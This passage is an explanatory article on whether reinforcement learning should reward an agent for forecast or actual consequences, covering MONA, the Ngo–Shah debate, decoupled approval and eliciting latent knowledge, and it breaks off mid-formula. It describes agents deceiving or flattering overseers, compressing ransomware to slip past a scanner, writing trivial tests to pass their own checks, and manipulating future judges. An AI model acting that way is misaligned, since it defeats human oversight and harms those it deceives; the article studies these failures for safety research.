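# Rewarding Actions for Predicted or for Actual Consequences in Reinforcement Learning

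## Two ways to score an action

Reinforcement learning methods train a computer system, called the agent, by trial and error. Each action the agent takes receives a numerical score, called the reward, and training then adjusts the agent so that highly rewarded actions become more likely. Engineers use these methods to train programs that play Go and Atari games, to choose which advertisement a web page shows, and to refine large language models after they have learned to imitate text.

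An outcome reward is a score based on what someone observed after the action, such as a win in a game or a yes from a customer. A forecast reward is a score based on what someone or something expects the action to lead to, before the result is known. The choice affects how noisy the training signal is, how credit is assigned to earlier actions, and what an agent can gain by deceiving its judge. Researchers disagree about which to use. In *MONA*, a 2025 paper from Google DeepMind, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues argue for rewarding forecasts in future systems whose plans humans can no longer follow. That year, another group proposed showing judges the simulated consequences of an action before they score it.

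### The learning loop

Suppose a software firm has a language model write to customers whose subscriptions are about to lapse. The *state* $s$ is what this assistant has to go on: the customer's file and the earlier messages. The *action* $a$ is the email it sends. Its *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability with which it picks each possible action in each state. The customer reacts, which produces a new state and a reward $r$, and the loop runs again until the episode ends. The record of one episode is a *trajectory*:

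$$\tau = (s_0, a_0, r_0, s_1, a_1, r_1, \dots, s_T)$$

Ordinary training aims at the sum of the rewards, so an email that earns nothing today can still be a good one if it leads to a sale next week. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the *return* from step $t$ as

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks rewards that arrive late. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 that is 15 steps away counts as 0.86 now, and one that is 17 steps away as 0.84. At $\gamma = 0$ later rewards drop out altogether, and Murphy calls such an agent myopic. Three further quantities build on the return:

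- The *value function*, $V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s_t = s]$, is the return to expect from state $s$ if the agent keeps following its policy.
- The *action-value function*, $Q_\pi(s,a)$, is the return to expect if the agent first takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its policy from then on.
- The *advantage*, $A_\pi(s,a) = Q_\pi(s,a) - V_\pi(s)$, is how much better that action is than the policy's average action in the same state.

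If the assistant's emails to a customer get an average reward of 0.5 and a careful email gets 0.6 on average, the careful email has an advantage of 0.1. Many training methods make actions with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely.

All three are expectations, which can't be observed directly. A trajectory gives a single return, which depends on all of its actions and on luck. *Credit assignment* is the problem of working out which of those actions deserve the reward or the blame. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of the problem for language models, reports that an answer to a hard competition mathematics problem can run to 30,000 tokens (word fragments) or more and is marked right or wrong only at the end. Agents that use tools take from ten to over a hundred turns, and in one software-engineering setup they averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens.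 GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a popular algorithm, samples several answers to the same prompt, compares each answer's reward with the group's average, and gives every token in an answer the same resulting advantage. If an agent makes a wrong tool call at turn 3 and fails, the dozens of sound actions that followed get the same penalty as the wrong call.

### Who forecasts, what the judge has seen, and how often feedback comes

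Discussions of "predicted" and "actual" consequences tend to conflate three independent questions: who makes the forecast, whether the judge has seen the result, and whether feedback comes per step or per attempt.

The forecaster may be a *critic*, a value function that the system learns during training. The plainest way to train one is to play each episode to its end and nudge $V(s_t)$ toward the return that followed. The alternative is *bootstrapping*, which puts the critic's own estimate in place of the part of the return that has not happened yet. The critic then moves toward the target

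$$r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}),$$

or toward a version that takes $n$ observed rewards first and the estimate after that. Murphy works through a small case: three squares in a row, a reward of 1 for stepping off the far end, and $\gamma = 0.9$. The first episode sets the estimate for moving forward from the last square to 1. The next one sets the middle square to 0.9, because it leads to a square now worth 1, and the third sets the first square to 0.81. The only reward was at the end, and the forecast carried it backwards one square per episode.

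Another way to forecast is with a *world model*, a learned simulator that predicts how the environment will respond to an action. A trainer can use it to run a continuation (a *rollout*) and add up the simulated rewards.

Or the forecaster may be an *overseer*, the person, model or procedure that scores the agent's actions. Farquhar and colleagues use the word *approval* for an overseer's estimate of how far an action improves future prospects. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the action that maximises $r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}[V(s')]$, the immediate reward plus the value of whatever state $s'$ comes next. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, maximises

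$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a),$$

the immediate reward plus the approval, and lets no later reward reach back to the action. Training in which later rewards have no such reach is *myopic optimisation*. Whatever foresight the training instils has to come through $r^A$. The approval itself could be a hand-written rule, a model of human preferences, or the verdict of a second AI system working from written principles.

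A critic learns from recorded rewards, and a world model usually does too, so their predictions will miss any kind of harm that nobody logs. An overseer can bring in knowledge from elsewhere, such as the fact that deceived customers tend to leave, but can also bring in misconceptions. With a critic, the reward is still the outcome, and the critic only estimates it sooner. Zhang treats critics, judges and world-model rollouts as proxies for an action's causal contribution until someone checks them against continuations or interventions.

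Whether the judge has seen the result is a separate matter. A rating given before the judge sees the consequences is *foresight feedback*; a rating given afterwards is *hindsight feedback*. For Farquhar and colleagues the defining rule of approval is that it should not depend on direct observation of what the action caused. There is a good deal of room between the extremes, though, and they lay out six ways to construct approval, in what they judge to be roughly decreasing order of safety. Applied to the email, they would go like this:

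1. The overseer asks whether the email would help if the overseer took over the correspondence from there.
2. The overseer estimates how useful the email is, assuming that the assistant carries on.
3. The overseer hands the estimate to a stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market or a research team.
4. The overseer finishes the correspondence in a simulator, or for real, and scores the email by how that went.
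5. The assistant finishes it in a simulator.
6. The assistant finishes it with the real customer and the approval simply reproduces the return, which is ordinary reinforcement learning again.

The ranking rests mostly on argument; Farquhar and colleagues leave a test of the whole range in a realistic setting to future work.

That leaves how often feedback comes. *Process supervision* gives feedback on each step, and *outcome supervision* gives it on the finished attempt only. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, write the difference as one between two kinds of data. Under process supervision the learner gets

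$$(s_1, a_1, r_1, \dots, s_H, a_H, r_H),$$

and under outcome supervision it gets

$$(s_1, a_1, \dots, s_H, a_H, R),$$

where $R$ is the total of the same rewards. The two differ in time resolution and in nothing else. Neither definition settles where the numbers came from, so the shared word "outcome" is unfortunate: in "outcome supervision" it describes how often feedback arrives, and in "outcome reward" it describes what the feedback is based on.

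### Step scores that come from results

A step can be scored without forecasting even though the attempt is not over, as much of the work on mathematical reasoning shows. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes the procedure behind three well-known systems, Math-Shepherd, MiPS and OmegaPRM. A language model completes a half-finished solution $N$ times, and the step's score is $K/N$, where $K$ is the number of completions that reach the right answer. If three of eight completions succeed, the score is 0.375, although a second batch could give a different count, as *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) points out.

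The score given at each step in this procedure is an average of observed results, not a prediction. Farquhar and colleagues exclude such scores from approval for that reason, and include Math-Shepherd among their examples. Jia and colleagues give the practice some theoretical support. They show that when the learner can run rollouts, the advantage function of any policy can serve as the step reward, while using $Q$ instead can lead to a worse policy.

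*SCAN* (2025) explains that a $K/N$ score measures the chance that the completing model will reach the answer from a given step, which depends on how good that model is. The score therefore doesn't establish whether the step itself is correct. A weak model can fail eight times from a correct step, and a strong one may repair a faulty step and succeed. Under *SCAN*'s labelling rule, a single success is enough to mark the step correct. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) collects the two kinds of score separately, using a language model to judge whether each step is correct and rollouts to measure how often the partial solution leads to the right answer. Researchers use the term "process reward model" for both kinds of scoring, as *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes. A judgement that a step is correct concerns the step as it stands, so strictly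 speaking it is neither an outcome nor a forecast.

Once someone trains a model to predict $K/N$ for new solutions, its scores are forecasts, and it is effectively a critic. The model's training labels came from actual results, but the agent's reward depends on those results only indirectly, through the model's predictions.

Scores for whole attempts can also depend on either predicted or actual consequences. A program that runs unit tests on finished code scores the attempt by an actual result. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare two finished answers, and a reward model learns from their choices. The raters normally choose before anyone has acted on an answer and found out whether it was any good.

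The table below shows the main kinds of score, with the renewal email as the example in each row. Any of them can be given per step or per attempt.

| Score | What goes into it | Who forecasts | Real result seen first? | For the email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed return | Every logged reward to the end of the episode | Nobody | Yes | Wait for the reply; a yes is 1 |
| Bootstrapped return | The first reward or rewards, then an estimate of the rest | Critic | In part | The customer asks about prices; the critic puts the rest at 0.7 |
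| Simulated rollout | Rewards from a continuation inside a simulator | World model | No | A simulated customer replies |
| Approval before the fact | An estimate of how useful the action will prove | Overseer | No | A manager reads the draft |
| Rating after the fact | An opinion formed with the consequences in view | Nobody, or the judge for whatever is still to come | Yes | A manager reads the draft and the reply |

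### Three emails

The numbers in this example are invented. The assistant can send one of three emails: a careful one (which gets a yes 60% of the time), a clumsy one (40%), or a misleading one (80%). A yes to either honest email is worth 1. A customer who says yes to the misleading email later finds out they were misled and takes a refund, which cancels the sale, and the further damage is worth −1. The firm logs the yes and closes the case, so its log doesn't include the refund or the damage.

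The true values are therefore 0.6 for the careful email, 0.4 for the clumsy one and 0.8 × (−1) = −0.8 for the misleading one. The logged outcomes average 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8. An overseer who reads each draft before it goes out might forecast 0.5, 0.4 and −0.5 if they spot the deception, or 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 if they fall for it.

| Email | True value | Logged outcomes | Overseer who spots the deception | Overseer who is fooled |
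|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Clumsy | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Misleading | −0.8 | 0.8 | −0.5 | 0.9 |
| Email with the top score | Careful | Misleading | Careful | Misleading |

The sign of an action's advantage shows whether training makes that action more or less likely. Suppose the assistant initially chooses each of the three emails equally often. With the logged outcomes, its average score is 0.6, so the advantages are +0.2 for the misleading email, −0.2 for the clumsy one and exactly 0 for the careful one. Training therefore moves the assistant toward deception and does not reinforce the careful email. With the true values, the average is about 0.07, and the advantages are roughly +0.53 for the careful email, +0.33 for the clumsy one and −0.87 for the misleading one.

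The forecast of the overseer who spots the deception is off by 0.1 for the careful email and by 0.3 for the misleading one, but the overseer still picks the right email because the choice depends only on which score is highest. The logged outcomes are exactly right about two of the three emails, yet choosing by them selects the worst one. More data will not fix this, because a larger sample reduces the noise in each average but the misleading email's average still settles at 0.8. The estimates for that email from a critic that learns from the log, or a world model that takes its rewards from the log, settle there too. The overseer who is fooled does slightly worse than the log, scoring the misleading email 0.4 above the careful one, compared with 0.2 in the log.

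A rating based on actual consequences depends on when it is given and how the consequences are recorded, because it can only count those recorded by then. A manager who sees the draft and the customer's acceptance will probably mark the misleading email up, but will mark it down if shown the refund request a month later.

With these numbers, neither method needs to be nearly perfect to pick the careful email. If the log recorded the refund and the damage for a share $q$ of the misled customers and scored each of those cases −1, the misleading email would average $0.8(1 - 2q)$, which falls below the careful email's 0.6 once $q$ passes one in eight. If a share $p$ of overseers were fooled, the misleading email would average $-0.5 + 1.4p$, which exceeds the careful email's 0.5 only once $p$ passes about 71%. But both calculations treat the share as fixed, while training rewards the assistant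 for moving toward wording that the log misses or the overseers believe.

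## What each score gives the agent a reason to influence

In 2020 the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued against myopic training. The perfect forecast of an action's consequences is its optimal action value, $Q^*(s,a)$, which is the expected return from taking the action and then behaving as well as possible. An agent under ordinary training and an agent that receives perfect approval both do well by working out which actions have a high $Q^*$, so if long-term planning helps one of them, it helps the other. Ngo concluded that rewarding forecasts does not by itself make an agent safer. It is also usually far easier to recognise a good result than to predict one, so an overseer would need a reason not to look at the results.

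Myopic training requires the overseer to know more. Suppose the renewal assistant sends an email whose value is hard to judge. Under ordinary training, the overseer can score it 0, wait for the customer's answer, and reward that; the algorithm then assigns credit back to the email. Under myopic training, the overseer has to score the email before the customer answers. Doing this for every action means understanding in advance each mechanism the agent ought to learn, so the overseer has to know more than the agent, perhaps much more. The Go program AlphaGo needed only a rule that recognises a won game. Ngo guessed that having to explain the merit of each move first would have delayed it by years or decades. Ngo also accepted that some forecasting is unavoidable for plans that take decades, because nobody can wait for their results.

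Farquhar and colleagues prove a version of Ngo's starting point. If the approval for an action equals the value, under an optimal policy, of the state it leads to, their myopic method finds a policy that is also optimal for the ordinary reward. They also consider a more realistic overseer, who knows how things would go if some expert took over after the current step. The agent then picks the action that would be best if the expert took over next. Because it does this at every step, its expected reward from any state is at least as high as the expert's. A myopic agent can therefore outperform the policy its approval is based on, at least as measured by the reward the system logs.

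### Turning approval into reward

Ngo's next argument needs no perfect forecaster. Take any approval function $M(s,a)$ and define the reward

$$R(s,a,s') = M(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} M(s',a'),$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $M$ counts as 0 once the episode is over. The optimal action value for any reward obeys

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\big].$$

Substituting $M$ for $Q^*$ makes the two maximum terms cancel, leaving $M(s,a)$ on both sides. So $M$ is the optimal action value for $R$, and ordinary training on $R$ has the same best policy as myopic training on $M$.

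In an invented example with $\gamma = 1$, the assistant either reads the customer's file or skips it, and then writes an email. The overseer gives reading an approval of 0.7 and skipping 0.5. The best email gets 0.6 after reading and 0.4 after skipping. The converted reward for reading is 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1, and the email adds 0.6, for a return of 0.7. Skipping earns 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, and the email adds 0.4, for a return of 0.5. Each route's return equals the approval of its first step if the assistant then writes the best email.

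Adding up the converted rewards over a whole episode shows why this works:

$$G_0 = \max_a M(s_0,a) - \sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \Big[\max_a M(s_t,a) - M(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

The return is the highest approval available at the start, minus the approval the agent gave up at each step by not taking the most approved action. The agent gains nothing by steering toward states where the overseer gives high approval, because the subtraction one step earlier cancels that approval. Summing the raw approvals instead would reward such steering.

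The cancellation fails if the agent can change the overseer. Suppose the assistant, while reading the file, leaves a flattering note that makes the overseer rate the later email at 0.9 instead of 0.6. Under myopic training, the first step earns 0.7 with or without the note. Under the converted reward, if the subtraction was based on the overseer's old standards, the first step earns 0.1 and the email earns 0.9. The note has raised the return from 0.7 to 1.0, so training reinforces it. Ngo said that the equivalence holds only while the agent cannot influence the training set-up, and that when it can, an ordinary agent learns to seek out the steps with inflated scores, while a myopic one does not do so systematically.

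Ngo thought this mattered little in practice, because an agent is unlikely to find a way into its own training code by chance, and one that got in would already have intended to. This argument applies better to tampering with training code than to milder kinds of influence. When Farquhar and colleagues had a language model write the tests that would later score its own code, ordinary training was enough to teach it to write trivial tests. Ngo also distinguished manipulating people from tampering with code, since an agent can manipulate people a little by chance, get a reward for it, and do it more.

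The formula's maximum is also hard to compute when the possible actions are all the emails anyone could write, though Ngo expected a close approximation to be feasible. Another participant in the debate pointed out that the formula works for any $M$, including approvals drawn at random. Nobody would expect an agent that follows random approvals to seek power. So the existence of an equivalent reward doesn't show that approval carries the usual dangers of reward. Whether it does depends on how the overseer arrives at the approval.

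### How much harm a small error does

Rohin Shah, who later developed MONA with Farquhar and colleagues, agreed with much of this, including the formula and the drawbacks of forecasting. Shah also agreed that training an agent myopically need not produce an agent that thinks myopically. But Shah argued that scoring actions one at a time helps protect against mistakes in the reward function. Most long-run totals are easier to raise with more resources and with nobody able to switch the agent off, so a slightly wrong reward function can make a catastrophe the highest-scoring plan. An overseer who scores each action would normally have to endorse the steps of such a plan before training reinforced them. Shah's example was a boat-racing game in which a program learned to go round in circles collecting points, which a person scoring each move would not have approved.

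Ngo answered with the example of an agent that collects berries. If it is rewarded for each berry, it has reason to acquire anything that helps it collect more, including power. It has the same reason if an overseer instead approves of whatever seems likely to lead to more berries, provided the overseer forecasts well. Shah replied that the overseer would object to an agent trying to take over the world to get berries. Ngo countered that a person who can spot a power grab can also penalise it through a reward, so a fair comparison has to assume an equally alert overseer in both cases.

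On those terms, the disagreement is largely about whether people are better at judging actions than at setting rewards. Shah thought so, and Farquhar and colleagues cite work that gives the view some support: human feedback often reflects foresight already, and researchers can model it as an advantage. Much also depends on what "small" means. If each approval is slightly off, independently of the others, the agent will mostly end up with nearly the best action. But if an overseer has one false belief about what customers will tolerate, the error affects every approval that depends on that belief.

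Shah also replied that an overseer who gives approval has already worked out how much credit each action deserves. If the approval is converted into a reward, the agent has to work this out again. With approval, the agent can learn to predict a fixed number, whereas the usual methods for learning $Q$ train toward a target that changes with their own estimates. Ngo granted that the myopic version would learn faster if the approval were merely converted into a reward. Ordinary training does better only if the overseer uses later evidence to correct earlier scores, for example by marking a speech after hearing the audience's response instead of from the draft.

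Shah saw no reason a myopic overseer couldn't also let the whole trajectory play out, then go back and approve or disapprove of each action in it. Ngo pointed out that this makes the overseer more open to manipulation. Suppose a series of actions manipulates the overseer into thinking that the final situation is wonderful. An overseer who looks at the whole series before scoring will approve of every action that led there, and training will reinforce them all, just as it would if the last step had carried a large reward. The overseer has then done the credit assignment that the algorithm would otherwise have done. Shah agreed that anyone worried about manipulation over $N$ actions should not let $N$ actions pass before scoring. Ngo revised the original argument, which had not distinguished immediate scoring from delayed scoring, and conceded that waiting removes some of the handicap of myopic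 training, though it increases the risk of manipulation.

Ngo thought that an agent could also influence overseers who score actions without waiting for the consequences, if they forecast well enough to be useful. Ngo's example is an agent that writes novels one paragraph at a time and plans a bestseller containing propaganda in favour of AI. To score the first paragraph, the overseer has to imagine how the book will continue, and if the imagined book is detailed enough, the overseer reads the propaganda in it and is swayed. A vaguer forecast would protect the overseer, but Ngo doubted that it could support good training. An overseer needs very precise predictions to approve of the right nuts and bolts for a rocket months before assembly, and persuasion seems to require less precision than engineering. This argument rests on plausibility and may well be wrong for particular tasks, since an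 overseer might know that a book contains propaganda without imagining its wording.

By the end, their remaining disagreement was about how an overseer would score a capable agent's actions. Ngo assumed the overseer would have to predict outcomes and rate them, in which case looking at the real outcomes seems better. Shah thought that people mostly act on learned habits and rules, and could approve of actions on the same basis. Shah was also relying on schemes in which AI assistance makes the overseer stronger than the agent being trained. For an agent stronger than its overseer, Shah did not expect myopic training to be much better than ordinary training.

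The position Shah defended goes back to Paul Christiano, who proposed approval-directed agents in 2014. In *Approval directed agents*, an agent called Arthur estimates how highly a human called Hugh would rate each available action after thinking it over at length, and takes the action with the highest estimate. Arthur has no goal of his own that he could pursue against Hugh's wishes. Christiano expected such an agent's failures to be mild. If Arthur were cleverer than Hugh supposed, the main loss would be that Arthur couldn't use all of his cleverness, which people could notice and fix by trial and error. Approval direction is a way of making decisions, though, while myopic training is a way of producing agents. Ngo complained that nobody had shown that myopic training produces agents that decide this way.

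### Which influences count toward the score

We can check claims about what an agent has reason to influence by drawing a *causal influence diagram*. It has nodes for decisions, for quantities that the environment determines, and for utilities, which are the quantities that the decision-maker is trying to raise. Arrows run from causes to effects. An agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on a node if it could get more utility by controlling that node directly. In 2021, Tom Everitt and co-authors proved that in a diagram with a single decision, such an incentive is possible exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision through that node to a utility node.

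Farquhar and colleagues apply the test to ordinary reinforcement learning, which scores an action by its immediate reward and all the discounted rewards that follow, and to Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), which counts only $r^I + r^A$. In the diagram the numbering shifts slightly, and $s_i$ stands for the state that the action $a_i$ produces. Their Theorem 3.1 then comes to this:

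| When the agent chooses $a_i$, can it have an incentive to control ... | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| the state that follows at once, $s_i$ | Yes | Yes |
| the immediate reward | Yes | Yes |
| the overseer's approval of $a_i$ | There is none | Yes |
| later states, $s_{i+1}, \dots, s_T$ | Yes | No |
| later rewards, $r_{i+1}, \dots, r_T$ | Yes | No |

The proof consists of following arrows. Under ordinary training every later reward is a utility for the present decision, and a path leads to each one:

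$$a_i \to s_i \to s_{i+1} \to \cdots \to s_j \to r_j$$

Every node along the path passes the test. Under MONA, only two utilities belong to the decision, the immediate reward and the approval, $r^A_i$, and the path to each runs from the action through the next state. The action still affects later states, but no arrow leads from those states to anything that counts toward this action's score.

The "No" entries are stronger than the "Yes" entries, because a "No" means that no environment with these arrows would create the incentive, while a "Yes" means only that some environment would. But the "No" entries also depend on the diagram representing the overseer correctly. If the overseer waits for the whole trajectory before approving, as Shah had suggested, the diagram needs arrows from $s_{i+1}$ and all the later states into $r^A_i$. The path $a_i \to s_i \to s_{i+1} \to r^A_i$ then restores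 the incentive to control what happens later, even though each action is still optimised only for its own score. Preventing this incentive therefore depends on the overseer not knowing the results when it approves, as well as on the short horizon. Ngo's objection to waiting follows from the same test.

Farquhar and colleagues use a hypothetical case to explain why the missing incentives would matter. An agent learning to make money with a computer discovers that it can email ransomware. Its overseers never foresaw this, but a basic scanner checks outgoing code and penalises the agent. Ordinary training may then teach the agent to compress the malicious code so that the scanner misses it, which leaves the overseers worse off than if they had only watched the agent without penalising it. Under MONA, compressing the code earns no extra approval because the overseer doesn't see it as progress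 toward anything. This holds even if the overseer has never thought about compression. The example works only if compressing and sending are separate steps. If the agent does both in one action and the scanner's penalty is part of that action's reward, evading the scanner immediately increases the reward.

The largest gap in the theorem's protection is the agent's incentive to control $r^A_i$. This gives the agent a reason to get approval by any means that work within one step, including making the overseer believe something false. The misleading renewal email that earned 0.9 from a fooled overseer is a hack of this kind, and MONA does not prevent it. Farquhar and colleagues advise designers to make steps no larger than an overseer can evaluate accurately, and to use other methods against deception within a step. They expect the limit on step size to be a severe constraint for strongly superhuman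 systems, and they can't say how small the steps would have to be.

The theorem is also about incentives during training, and a trained system can do things that training gave it no incentive to do. Language models, for example, learn by predicting one word at a time, yet they write coherent paragraphs. Farquhar and colleagues, citing Ngo, note that a model given a general character might pursue hacks that no reward encouraged. Their method removes one reason for an agent to plan against its overseers but does not rule out others.

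A shorter horizon also does not reliably reduce every kind of bad outcome. MONA has an intermediate form in which the agent counts its rewards over the next few steps and relies on approval for what comes after. Counting more steps should usually bring a higher return and more room for hacks, but Farquhar and colleagues construct a decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead gets a return of 91 and an agent that looks two steps ahead gets −91, because the choice that looks better over two steps leads to a bad outcome later. For the same reason, a short-sighted agent can enter a long reward hack by accident if the first steps happen to be worth taking on their own. They reasonably consider this much less dangerous than an active search for hacks, but this possibility prevents them from proving that myopic optimisation excludes any particular class of hack.

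### Judging a future from outside it

Two older remedies let the agent keep planning ahead and instead try to protect the judgement from its influence. The first deals with an agent that could get high reward by altering its own reward function to return high numbers for everything. Everitt and co-authors proposed that the agent predict the future each plan leads to and score that future with its current reward function. A plan to rewrite the function then gains nothing from the rewritten version, and the current function will probably score the plan low because it achieves little else.

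Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, build a thought experiment around a planner of this type. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. It has a learned model that predicts what the camera will show after any sequence of actions. People look at the predicted footage and say how good it looks, and the system searches for actions whose predicted footage they would like. The model learns from real results, but the judgement comes before the action. With $f(s,a)$ for the predicted footage and $H_{\text{now}}$ for the verdict of today's people, the system picks the action that maximises

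$$H_{\text{now}}\big(f(s,a)\big).$$

Because the judges rate a plan's predicted footage by their present standards, the system gains nothing by changing their minds later. It can still gain a great deal by changing what the camera records, since a plan that swaps the diamond for a fake, or puts a picture in front of the lens, has predicted footage that the judges would rate highly.

The obvious fix is to ask the predictive model whether the footage shows what is really in the room. Christiano and colleagues explain why it is hard to train a model to answer honestly. People can supply correct answers only in cases they understand, and in those cases the honest answer matches the one a person would give after watching the footage. A model that learns to predict the person's answer therefore performs perfectly in training, but later reports that the diamond is safe whenever the footage would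 convince a human. They propose several ways to make training favor honest answers and find a counterexample to each of the simpler ones.

The other remedy is *decoupled approval*, which Jonathan Uesato and co-authors proposed in 2020. It separates the action that the agent takes from the action that the overseer rates. The agent draws two actions independently from its policy, carries out one of them, $b$, and asks the overseer about the other, $a$. Suppose that carrying out $b$ distorts whatever rating comes next by an amount $c(b)$, so that the agent receives $A(a) + c(b)$, where $A(a)$ is the overseer's honest opinion. A standard training update multiplies this number by $\nabla \log \pi(a \mid s)$, the direction that makes $a$ more likely. On average the distortion contributes

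$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \log \pi(a \mid s)\big] \cdot \mathbb{E}\big[c(b)\big] = 0.$$

The first factor is zero because the probabilities of all the actions must add up to 1, so raising some lowers others by the same total. If the agent carried out the rated action, the two factors could not be separated, and training would favour actions that inflate the rating.

Suppose the assistant flatters its overseer half the time, and flattery adds 0.5 to the next rating. Every email the overseer might rate then gains 0.25 on average, whether or not that email is flattering, so the average differences between their ratings stay the same. This works only if flattery raises the ratings of all emails equally. If it makes the overseer favor flattering emails, then $c$ also depends on $a$, and the distortion no longer cancels out. Farquhar and colleagues consider decoupled approval similar in spirit to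 their own method but say it rests on stronger assumptions.

### When the action changes the judge

An action can also change the people who will later judge it. Christiano and colleagues imagine a brilliant marketer who wants to fill the world with paperclips and selects a ten-second advertisement for someone to watch. Five years later, the viewer decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes their time to making them. If asked then how things turned out, the viewer will say very well. The marketer gets this approval without touching a sensor or a reward function, and the viewer may notice nothing wrong in the intervening years.

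Hindsight feedback gives an agent a reason to show that advertisement. Write $\tau_a$ for what actually happens after action $a$, and $H_a$ for the verdict of people who have lived through it. Training on hindsight ratings favours the action with the highest

$$H_a(\tau_a).$$

The action appears twice in this expression, so the agent can raise the score by improving the world or by altering the people who judge it. The action appears only once in the planner's score from the vault example, $H_{\text{now}}(f(s,a))$. People who see the paperclip future before anyone shows them the advertisement can reject that future, because they don't yet care for paperclips. An honest answer about whether the diamond is in the vault would not help here. Christiano and colleagues aim only for answers to questions that people already understand, and they do not expect a model trained that way to recognise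 subtle manipulation.

An algorithm that appears to work by foresight can still lose its advantage if its judges defer to the people in the predicted future. Paperclips are an easy case because anyone can see that something has gone wrong. But a real future shaped by advanced AI might contain unfamiliar technologies, customs and beliefs, and today's judges might not be able to tell whether its inhabitants are content because things went well or because they were manipulated. The judges will be tempted to go by how happy those people seem. Since manipulation can also make people happy, this would restore the incentive to manipulate them that foresight was supposed to remove.

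The same thing happens if the predictive model forecasts written assessments by future people instead of camera footage, because judges who read a glowing assessment can only pass it on. In the extreme case, the model predicts only the rating that someone will give afterwards. For example, a system might score each renewal email by the satisfaction rating it expects from the customer a week later. The score arrives before the result, so it is a forecast reward by definition, yet the assistant has the same reason to mislead the customer as it would if the score waited for the real rating. Farquhar and colleagues give a related warning that traders in a prediction market would price in a hack that raises the final score, without telling anyone that it was a hack. The incentive depends on whose standards the score finally applies and whether the action could have changed them.

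A partial solution is to have future people judge futures other than their own. Christiano and colleagues suggest this because an AI system might find it easier to make its users satisfied than to earn money for them in a competitive economy. If the evaluator doesn't live in the future being judged, the system gains nothing by making that future's inhabitants easy to please. This applies decoupling to whole futures. The evaluator still has to understand a world very different from their own, so the scheme has the same difficulty that Ngo saw in judging actions ahead of time.

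Christiano and colleagues have another idea for advertisements, which doesn't require anyone to detect the manipulation. Before watching, a person has no strong preference among the many ten-second advertisements they could see. Nearly all of the people they might become would dislike a world of paperclips, and only the one who sees the marketer's choice would favour it. They therefore propose that the system give weight to what the person would conclude on average across futures that looked equally good beforehand. They call this their best current guess and give a counterexample. If most mixtures of air slowly made people lose their reason, the average over mixtures would favour the conclusions of people who had lost it. The system would also have to know to give extra weight to conditions close to the ones people are used to.

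To keep the forecasts manageable, Christiano and colleagues would have people judge only a short way ahead. Someone today compares the versions of themselves that might exist in 24 hours, notices, for instance, that one has missed a meal, and chooses which one to trust with the next decision. That person chooses a successor in the same way, and the chain continues until someone understands enough to judge the distant future. The AI system has to predict what these people would decide, but the researchers think rough predictions would do, because in the meantime the system mainly has to keep people safe and their options open. Small errors could build up along the chain. The researchers accept that risk as one people already run, since anyone's choices today help determine who will make the choices tomorrow.

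## Noise, bias and credit in the mathematics

Even without deception or tampering, the choice between rewarding predicted and actual consequences affects how quickly an agent learns and which actions it learns to repeat. Suppose the renewal assistant writes only honest emails, the log records everything that matters, and the overseer forecasts in good faith. A reward based on the actual outcome is then right on average but noisy. Using the overseer's forecast instead reduces the noise but adds the overseer's forecasting error.

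### Twenty-four answers against one forecast

Let $\mu$ be an action's true value and $X$ any estimate of it. The expected squared error of $X$ has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(X-\mu)^2\big] = \mathrm{Var}(X) + \big(\mathbb{E}[X]-\mu\big)^2$$

The variance is the scatter caused by chance. The other term is the square of the *bias*, the error that remains after chance effects average out.

The careful email gets a yes from 60% of customers, so $\mu = 0.6$. One customer's answer, recorded as 1 or 0, is an unbiased estimate of $\mu$ with variance 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and averaging $n$ independent answers reduces the variance to $0.24/n$. If an overseer always forecasts 0.5, the forecast has no variance and a squared bias of 0.1² = 0.01. The expected squared errors are equal at $n = 24$, and with more answers than that, their average is the better estimate. This break-even point depends heavily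 on the overseer's skill. It is 6 answers if the forecast is off by 0.2 and 96 if it is off by 0.05.

A trainer can also combine the two. With weight $w$ on the forecast, the expected squared error is

$$(1-w)^2\,\frac{0.24}{n} + w^2 \times 0.01,$$

which at $n = 24$ and $w = \tfrac12$ comes to 0.005, half the error of either one alone. The catch is that the best weight depends on how wrong the forecast is, and the trainer usually doesn't know that until plenty of results have arrived.

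A forecast has a further advantage when all that matters is which email scores higher, because the overseer ranks the careful email above the clumsy one before anyone has sent either. When the emails are scored by the actual answers, the clumsy one still scores higher about 6% of the time, even with 24 answers to each. An error that affects both forecasts equally would not change their ranking.

The figure $0.24/n$ assumes that the answers are independent. Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, works out what happens when they are not. If every pair of results has correlation $\rho$, the average of $W$ results has variance

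$$\frac{\sigma^2}{W}\big(1 + (W-1)\rho\big),$$

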